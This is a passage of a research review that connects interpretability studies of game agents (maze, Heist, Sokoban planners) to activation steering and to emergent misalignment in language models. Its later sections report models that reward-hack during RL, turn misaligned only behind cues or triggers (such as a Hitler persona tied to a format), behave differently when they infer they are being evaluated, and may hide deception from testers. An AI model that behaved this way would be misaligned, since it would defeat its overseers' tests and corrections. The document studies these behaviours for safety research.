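The offset contains no location, unlike the edit Turner's team made to channel 55 in the maze network, which specified where the agent should go. The network still had to find the green key, so the offset seems closer to changing what the agent pursues. However, the objects apparently stayed in the same arms, so it may partly have changed a preference for a direction. As with channel 55, the edit may also have changed a belief rather than a goal, by making the network respond as if the agent already had the blue key.

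### Erasing the places to visit

In a second test, the researcher set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The walls stayed the same, so the agent could still enter those arms, but in every trial it went to the fourth. It avoided the zeroed arms even after the researcher shuffled the objects among them. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to steer the agent this way, and leaving out one of the 13 reduced the success rate by up to 25%.

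Unlike the maze network's cheese-tracking channels, these channels therefore mark places worth visiting, whatever object is there.

The researcher warned that the offsets may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses to choose a target. The offsets push activations into combinations that don't occur in play, and the network's weights may respond to these in ways unrelated to its usual choices. The same problem affected another experiment that edited one location in one channel, where most of the successful values were higher than 99.9% of those the network normally produces. Zero is an ordinary value for these channels, so the zeroing test is better evidence of the natural mechanism. The warning also applies to the unnaturally strong edit to channel 55 in the maze network.

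### What remains of the separate circuits

The Heist agent supports the claim about contextual goals that Turner listed in the discussion of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, since its target depends on how far it has got in the level. It counts against a simple version of Turner's claim about separate circuits, because nobody found a group of channels in the later layers that an experimenter could delete to stop the agent pursuing the green key without affecting its pursuit of the other objects. The researcher also tried steering vectors like those from the maze project, but they worked much less well than the uniform offset.

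The choice of target does seem separable from the skill of getting there in this agent. The maze network showed something similar, with shared "up" and "right" channels in its last layers. An engineer who wanted to remove one goal from such a network would have to change a setting that all its goals share, which could easily affect the other goals.

The two networks were trained on different problems, though. In Heist, only one object is the right target at any moment and the order never changes, so a network can reuse one set of channels for every target. In the maze, the cheese and the corner sometimes drew the mouse in different directions. The Heist network was also much shallower, which may have forced it to reuse channels, and most of the results for it come from a single saved version. Training the 15-layer network on Heist would show whether the game or the size of the network caused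 the sharing of channels.

### A puzzle that rewards looking ahead

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. One careless push can therefore make the level impossible, whereas a wrong turn in the cheese maze adds only a few steps.

The Sokoban networks use a 2019 design called a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three convolutional layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move, which amounts to nine layers of computation. It also carries activations over to the next move, so it can continue an earlier calculation. The maze network doesn't repeat its layers or carry activations between moves. Like the maze agent, a DRC is model-free, meaning that its designers do not give it a model of the game in which to try out moves.

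In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that a model-free agent plans. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square of the grid, from which side the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer was one of the four directions or "never". Each probe had only 160 weights and read the 32 activations at a single square. It still did far better than a similar probe that read the game's own description of that square, so the network must have computed most of the answer itself.

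The answers usually formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the grid. During the first few moves, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some levels, the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one or changed which box would go to which target. Bush and colleagues took this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, though they had picked out these examples.

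### Changing the plan

The causal tests are stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations g at chosen squares:

g′ = g + w

where w is the direction that a probe associates with a particular answer. They added "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long way round in 98.8% of cases, and in a second set of levels it pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random directions of similar size achieved 27.8% and 4.1%.

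These levels were simple and had a ready alternative. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used difficult levels from a standard collection. They added only as much of the probe's direction p as they needed to bring its score, h · p, up to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / (p · p)

If the score is 12 and α is 30, the edit raises it by 18, and if the score is already above 30, the edit does nothing. On average, editing the planned direction of a box changed what happened to the box in 49.3% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when success meant that the box could be redirected in at least one of the three other directions.

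Edits that would have pushed a box against a wall tended to fail if the network later needed to move the box away from that wall. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. We would expect this of an agent that checks its plans, but the edits changed only one square, so the network may also have been responding to contradictory information in the other squares.

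Editing the agent's own planned direction worked in at most 20.7% of cases, compared with 98.8% for Bush and colleagues. Their test was very different, though, because they edited several squares and repeated the edits as the agent walked. In a crowded level, the plan for the boxes also largely determines where the agent has to walk.

### Extra time to think

A network that plans step by step should do better with more time. Researchers can give a DRC extra time by showing it the same picture repeatedly before letting it move. Six of these "thinking steps" add 54 layers of computation, and they raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. The plan that researchers decoded with probes also became longer and more accurate during these steps. In the levels that the agent solved only with extra time, it had otherwise placed its first box about four steps too early.

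Bush and colleagues also tested versions of their agent saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could read its plans well, which links the plans to the improvement.

The DRC also learned to give itself more time to plan. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops. They rated plans from 0 to 100 by how well the probes predicted the boxes' movements. Plans scored 51 at the start of a loop and 68 at comparable moments outside loops, then improved by 0.96 points per step during loops and 0.60 outside them. Giving the DRC six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about three-quarters of the early loops.

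Someone who watched only the agent's behaviour might have mistaken the circling for a lapse in skill, or even for a learned preference for circles. When an agent plans, a detour can serve the intended goal in ways an observer can't see, so behaviour becomes a less reliable guide to the agent's goal.

### How the weights build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that probes were not necessary. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 directly represent planned movement. If a "right" channel is active at a square, a box on that square is due to go right. By reading the weights that connect these channels, the researchers worked out much of the method:

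1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent activate the path channels in the squares beside them.
2. Other filters copy each activation to the next square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Obstacles produce negative activations, which the same filters carry back along the route until it disappears and another can take its place.
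4. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one is left.

To test the division into channels, they erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. For a fairer comparison, they erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which reduced it by 41.3%. Multiplying the weights of the copying filters by 1.4 enabled a network trained on 10 by 10 grids to solve a 40 by 40 level. They found the same kinds of filter in four networks trained from other random seeds.

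### Was search too awkward for these networks?

In 2023, Turner expressed doubts about search in deep convolutional networks but allowed for an exception if the architecture changed considerably. A DRC's architecture is considerably different, so its plans do not contradict his view.

These results show that the maze network was not too small to plan. The DRC that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has 1.29 million parameters, about a third as many as the maze network. Its main advantages are probably that it can repeat its calculation and that its training punished moves made without looking ahead.

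Better evidence against Turner comes from ResNets, which, like the maze network, are convolutional networks without the DRC's repeated passes. Bush and colleagues report some evidence that a ResNet plans in Sokoban, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that one represents a plan that affects its moves. Most of their other findings about the DRC did not carry over to the ResNet, and both teams discuss it only briefly. A network without repeated passes can therefore have some sort of plan, but nobody has shown that it builds and revises plans as a DRC does.

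Turner was right that long routes are difficult for such networks, even for the DRC. In a test on grids with one long zigzag corridor, it solved every level up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, regardless of how much computing time it had.

Whether the DRC searches depends on what counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined it as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC did not do this, because they found no sign that it assigned a value to each plan. In the 2025 paper, the path activations served as a rough value, positive on routes to a target and negative at obstacles. The researchers concluded that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, a type of system that Hubinger and colleagues had discussed only hypothetically in 2019.

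That conclusion is reasonable if an optimizer only has to build competing routes and keep one that works. But the DRC doesn't compare the lengths of its routes. The game deducts 0.1 points per step, yet the path activations are no weaker on a long route. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the copying filters finish it sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. The DRC thus relies on a proxy of its own, the first route to connect, which coincided with the shortest route in training but can differ from it, though the consequences here are harmless.

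### Planning towards which goal?

An agent can plan without having one fixed goal, and vice versa. The game agents have provided evidence about planning or about fixed goals, but never about both.

| Agent | Does it plan? | Does it have one fixed goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Maze mouse | No evidence that it does | Its target depends on the layout of the maze |
| Heist agent | Not tested | Its target depends on the stage of the level |
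| Brown and Young's maze agents | Not tested | Their preferences are fairly consistent on average |
| Sokoban DRC | Yes | Not tested with the targets separated from a proxy |

The Sokoban levels had boxes and targets in many different places, and every test level had the same objective as the training levels. The DRC's plans all led towards getting boxes onto targets, which fits a single goal, but the maze-solving mouse also seemed to seek only cheese until researchers moved the cheese.

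An agent's internals can't settle the question by themselves either. The DRC contains many pieces of route that compete for control, which might look familiar to a shard theorist, but these pieces are alternative ways of reaching the same kind of target. The mouse's cheese and corner signals, by contrast, led to different places. Competition between circuits is evidence of several goals only if the circuits still push the agent towards different targets when the way to each target is clear.

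The obvious experiment is to train a DRC on levels whose targets always lie in the top-right corner, then test it on levels whose targets lie elsewhere. If it planned routes to the empty corner and pushed boxes there, it would be a planner with a misgeneralized goal, and its path channels might show this before it pushed anything. It may do better than the mouse, because its backward routes start from squares that look like targets, and an empty corner doesn't look like one. A decoy object that always lay beside the target in training might mislead it more easily.

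### The nearest tests in 2026

Nobody seems to have published an experiment of this kind. The closest work from 2026 is Brown and Young's study of preferences, which did not examine whether its convolutional agents plan. They found that after an agent had trained on a second goal, it still valued features of the first, even when the two goals had no feature in common. If planners behave the same way, retraining one on the right goal might leave it with some attraction to the old goal and the skill to pursue it.

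AI systems may advance this research by doing it themselves. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a group of AI research agents an agent trained on a box-pushing puzzle and asked them whether it forms internal plans and how these guide its behaviour. The research agents worked without internet access or human help. On average, they recovered 8.33 (75.8%) of the 11 findings into which Du and Chung had divided Bush and colleagues' paper. They did best at finding plans with probes, did less well at changing behaviour by editing the plans, and missed that the network plans from both ends.

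The original paper might have been in the training data of the language models behind these agents. But other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6.1% to 19.2% of the findings, so memorization is unlikely to explain the result. Du and Chung's question was about plans. A similar group of agents could be asked to identify a planner's goal, starting with a planner whose training levels were consistent with more than one goal.

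## 2023–2026: what carried over to language models

Turner's team's maze project produced a method for editing activations and some evidence for shard theory, a theory about goals. The method was applied to language models within months, and other researchers have since tested it on dozens of them. Shard theory has had no comparable test on language models, and the method could work even if the theory were false. However, studies of how language models misbehave after narrow training bear on the theory's claim that context triggers goals.

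### From the cheese vector to Activation Addition

In January 2023, Turner had seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes but already thought the same arithmetic might change a language model. Suppose one prompt leads the model to write something nice and another something nasty. The difference between the activations on the two prompts would be a "niceness vector", and adding it to the model's activations later might make the model nicer. Turner gave a 60% probability that such edits could quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining. Turner lowered the estimate to 35% in early March, after several other vectors had failed on the maze agent, and raised it to 65% five days later as new results came in.

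Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, developed the idea into a method called Activation Addition. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer updates a list of activations for every token. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and save the activations at one layer.
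2. Subtract the second set from the first to get a steering vector.
3. Multiply the vector by a number c, which sets the strength of the edit.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the result at the same layer, and let the model continue.

In symbols, the edited activations are

h′ = h + c × (h₊ − h₋)

where h₊ and h₋ come from the two contrasting prompts and h from the user's. Without the edit, GPT-2 continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" vector, it continued with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, mention them in more than 90% of its texts, compared with about 2% before. Effects on less obvious properties were smaller. Steering reduced the toxicity of one model's text by 16% and another's by 5%, and made the first model noticeably less fluent.

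A vector from a single pair of prompts can reflect accidental differences between them. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues therefore averaged the differences in activations over many pairs of examples, such as factual and made-up answers. They added the average to increase a behaviour and subtracted it to reduce it, whereas the maze vectors had mostly worked in only one direction.

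Turner claimed credit for his early forecast about changing models' values when Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a steered version of its Claude model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering had clearly spread by then, but making a model mention a bridge in every conversation is a much cruder effect than changing its values.

### How well does steering work?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering Google's Gemma 2 models with prompting them, which means telling them in words what to do. Prompting beat every steering method tested. Fine-tuning, which means training the weights further on chosen examples, came second.

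At Google, Turner and Kurzeja ran into the same problem when they trained steering vectors for two Gemini 1.5 models. The vectors raised scores by more than 10% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. After Google updated the models, steering still raised the score from 75% to 92.6%, but putting 256 worked examples in the prompt raised it to 95%, and fine-tuning did at least as well. Turner called the result largely negative and said that Ryan Greenblatt, who was sceptical of steering, had predicted it better.

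A steering vector that works on average can still fail on individual inputs. In 2024, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* reported that a vector's effect varied greatly from one input to the next. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to create a vector. All seven had the intended effect on average, but they often shifted individual answers in the opposite direction. Results on one model also don't reliably predict results on another. *Steering off Course* tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that their effectiveness varied substantially.

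Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality to study why steering is unreliable. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. For example, in a layer with two activations, two pairs might give the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0.5), points halfway between them and matches neither. Braun concluded that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

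Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* gives an example of such a representation. In one Llama model, the activations for the seven days of the week form a rough circle. Moving the activations along the circle shifts the model's answer from one day to the next. Moving them in a straight line between two days cuts across the circle, and along the way, the model gives answers that aren't days.

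Steering can also change behaviours that nobody meant to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested 67 behaviours in three models and found that steering one often changed many others. The similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors explained at most 23% of these side effects, although a more elaborate method could forecast them well. In *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), some steering methods failed on ordinary inputs, and others worked but noticeably reduced the model's abilities. Rewriting the input in Base64, which encodes the same text in different characters, made steering less effective across methods and models.

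Larger models may be harder to steer. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, describes an attempt to steer Google's Gemma 3 models into saying that the caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models gave this wrong answer at some steering strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent before giving it. The author suspected that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. The maze network similarly seemed to have cheese-seeking mechanisms that the edits missed. However, this was a quick test of the simplest steering method, and a well-known fact may be unusually hard to change.

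Turner's forecast therefore looks about half right. Simple vectors can change what a language model writes without retraining, but not reliably enough to replace prompting or fine-tuning. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes existing evaluations as fragmented, so a fairer comparison may still change how the methods rank.

### Why steering is not evidence of shards

Shard theory is about what reinforcement builds, but GPT-2-XL was trained only to predict text, without reinforcement learning. To predict text well, it had to represent weddings, love and hate. The wedding vector shows that an experimenter can find and use such a representation. Even if "reinforcement" is defined broadly enough to include training a text predictor, the experiment gives no evidence about which contexts activate the supposed wedding shard.

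Steering could work just as well on a system with one fixed goal, because many steering vectors may change only what the model represents about the text or the speaker. Similarly, the edits to channel 55 in the maze network may have changed only the network's representation of where the cheese was.

The poor reliability of steering is also weak evidence against shard theory. If changing one behaviour also changes ten others, the behaviours may share circuits, or the vector may be too crude to isolate separate ones. Shared circuits would count against the claim that an experimenter can alter each goal separately, but a crude vector would not. A more informative experiment would train a model to pursue two goals in different contexts, then try to remove one and leave the other intact.

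### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Researchers can test the claim about context without using steering, by training a language model to behave badly in one setting and seeing where else it does so. If language models were like the maze mouse, we might expect the bad behavior to appear mainly in situations that resemble the training.

In a 2025 paper, Jan Betley and colleagues described fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code, without being asked for it and without warning the user. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time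 on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

In a control experiment, the code in the training data was equally insecure, but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model's later behaviour therefore depended both on the code it learned to write and on what the request implied about the assistant's intentions.

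Betley's team trained the model on bad behaviour directly, so their result isn't quite goal misgeneralization, in which agents like those in CoinRun learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. A closer parallel comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025. MacDiarmid had also worked on the maze network. The models in this study learned during reinforcement learning to get high scores without doing the tasks properly, and became misaligned in other ways too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports broad misalignment after reinforcement learning, so the effect isn't limited to training on written examples.

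The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost at once, until the researchers found that the good and bad examples differed in length. After they corrected for length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Nadaf's own comparison, on a smaller model, didn't reproduce the difference between ordinary insecure code and code requested for teaching. Models trained on ordinary insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on code requested for teaching.

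### Misbehaviour behind a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that even in the original experiments, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions were worded to resemble a coding task. The researchers then asked whether common remedies remove the misalignment or only confine it to such contexts.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry and 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. The table compares these results with those from their experiments on insecure code.

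| What the model trained on | Cue added to the questions | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes (GPT-4o) | Sea or fishing theme | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary help (GPT-4o) | Request for a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary help (GPT-4o) | Request for a Python string | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
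| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations (GPT-4o) | Request for a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Claim that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Training on 10,000 ordinary conversations afterwards nearly eliminated the problem, even when the cue was present, while mixing examples of ordinary help into the original training mainly hid it. A developer who asked only the usual questions would have seen little difference between the two models.

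MacDiarmid and colleagues found the same pattern after reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, further safety training on chat-like prompts reduced the cheating models' misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained when the models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. The safety training resembled the widened cheese regions in the maze, where heading towards the top right was still a good first move in every training level, so training did little to correct it. Chat-like prompts may similarly have done little to correct misbehaviour in agent tasks.

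A trigger can also be arbitrary. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. The model normally called itself ChatGPT, but when a question asked for that format, it claimed to be Hitler in 31% of replies, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

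Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent this with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that makes the odd behaviour seem acceptable during training. They used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona at a substantial rate. Inoculation prompts worked better for MacDiarmid and colleagues, reducing misalignment by 75% to 90%, but their tests didn't include the prompt from training.

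Some misalignment is narrow in content as well as in context. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on well-behaved examples can make a model behave worse in a related domain while leaving other domains mostly unaffected. The main exception was privacy in two Llama models. In the smaller one, safety training led to misaligned answers on 13% of the privacy tests, compared with 31.2% after privacy training.

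### Shards or a character?

These results support part of shard theory. Context has a large effect on whether the misbehaviour appears, and the training history gives some indication of which contexts matter, as Turner had claimed for the maze agent. The opposite instruction is especially informative because it made the model more likely to adopt a strange character, when a model that simply followed the instruction's meaning should have become less likely to. This apparently happened because the wording resembled the training prompt. It is rather like a mouse that responds to cheese on the other side of a wall because nearby cheese led to reward in training.

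The models' behaviour once a cue appears is harder to explain from the fine-tuning alone. A model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned advice about making money, although the fine-tuning had not rewarded such advice. Dubiński and colleagues stress that misbehaviour triggered by a cue is as broad as ordinary emergent misalignment. In the maze, by contrast, context determined which of two narrow targets the agent pursued, and both had coincided with reward in training.

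*The persona selection model*, which Anthropic researchers set out in 2026, offers an explanation for this breadth. A language model learns to imitate many characters when it trains on human text. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. An Assistant that slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, so a model trained to do this also becomes more likely to say other things a malicious character would say. Writing insecure code is not a sign of malice if the user asks for it to teach a class. Owain Evans, who worked on the emergent misalignment studies, gives a similar explanation in a 2026 interview that Qureshi summarised.

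Evidence from inside the models fits this account. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a "misaligned persona" feature that controls emergent misalignment. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's pretraining data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues steered individual features in four open models. This steering could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model almost to normal.

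Nadaf found the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the words were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects and found nearly the same directions in all of them.

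| Edit | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning, no edit | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning with the directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| No fine-tuning, directions added strongly | 45.4% |

Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. A structure that several kinds of bad advice share looks more like one character than a set of separate shards. However, all the measurements come from one model, and removing the directions also prevented it from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the broad and narrow behaviours can be separated. It also doesn't settle the old question about channel 55, since the directions may represent who is speaking more than what the speaker wants.

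One commenter on the persona selection model objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily. Most people who write insecure code are careless or poorly trained, so a language model that learned to write it might have stayed well-meaning. An author replied that many of the training examples looked malicious and pointed to a clearer case, in which a language model trained to use old-fashioned names for birds began to answer as if it were the 19th century. The bird names are stronger evidence, but the commenter was right to ask for predictions made in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also criticises explanations that treat language models as people, and proposes explaining the results by how the training data relate to what the model has already learned.

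*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for looking at prior learning, whether or not it takes the form of characters. Misalignment was broad but uneven in the experiments, and a model's activations on a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) says the reason for such broad generalization is still contested.

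A defender of shard theory could say that learning from human text had already built a "malicious author" shard, which the insecure code then strengthened. This would explain both the broad behaviour and the cues, but shard theorists had not named that shard beforehand. The two accounts are also compatible. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", characters that particular contexts bring out.

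On this evidence, the game experiments are more useful for predicting when a learned goal will appear than what it will be. A designer could have guessed "go right" from CoinRun's training levels. Someone who looked only at the 6,000 pieces of insecure code might have guessed that a model trained on them would write insecure code, but probably not that it would praise dictators.

### What the mice and the models don't share

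The maze network started from random weights and learned only from mazes, whereas a language model learns from a vast amount of human writing before anyone fine-tunes it. If the persona selection model is right, some of a language model's wrong goals could resemble ambition, resentment or other human motives, which would make them easier to recognise than a preference for one colour channel. The researchers who proposed the model are unsure how complete it is, and a reader asked whether it would still hold as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training.

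Researchers can also change a language model's behaviour by training it on descriptions of that behaviour, which was not possible with the maze-solving mouse. "The Persona Selection Model" cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds certain labels to its code only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added the labels when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

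The mouse has no memory, so its context is a single picture. A language model can draw on a whole conversation or a long record of its own actions, so many more things could trigger its behavior than the distance to the cheese. A tester who doesn't know the training data is unlikely to guess them all.

Language models can also recognise tests. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* quotes Apollo, an outside evaluator, which could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 showed little deception partly because it knew it was being evaluated. When researchers move the cheese, the mouse cannot tell that the maze is a test, so its route shows what it would do in any maze that looked the same. A language model that behaves well in a test may behave worse when it does not recognise the situation as a test.
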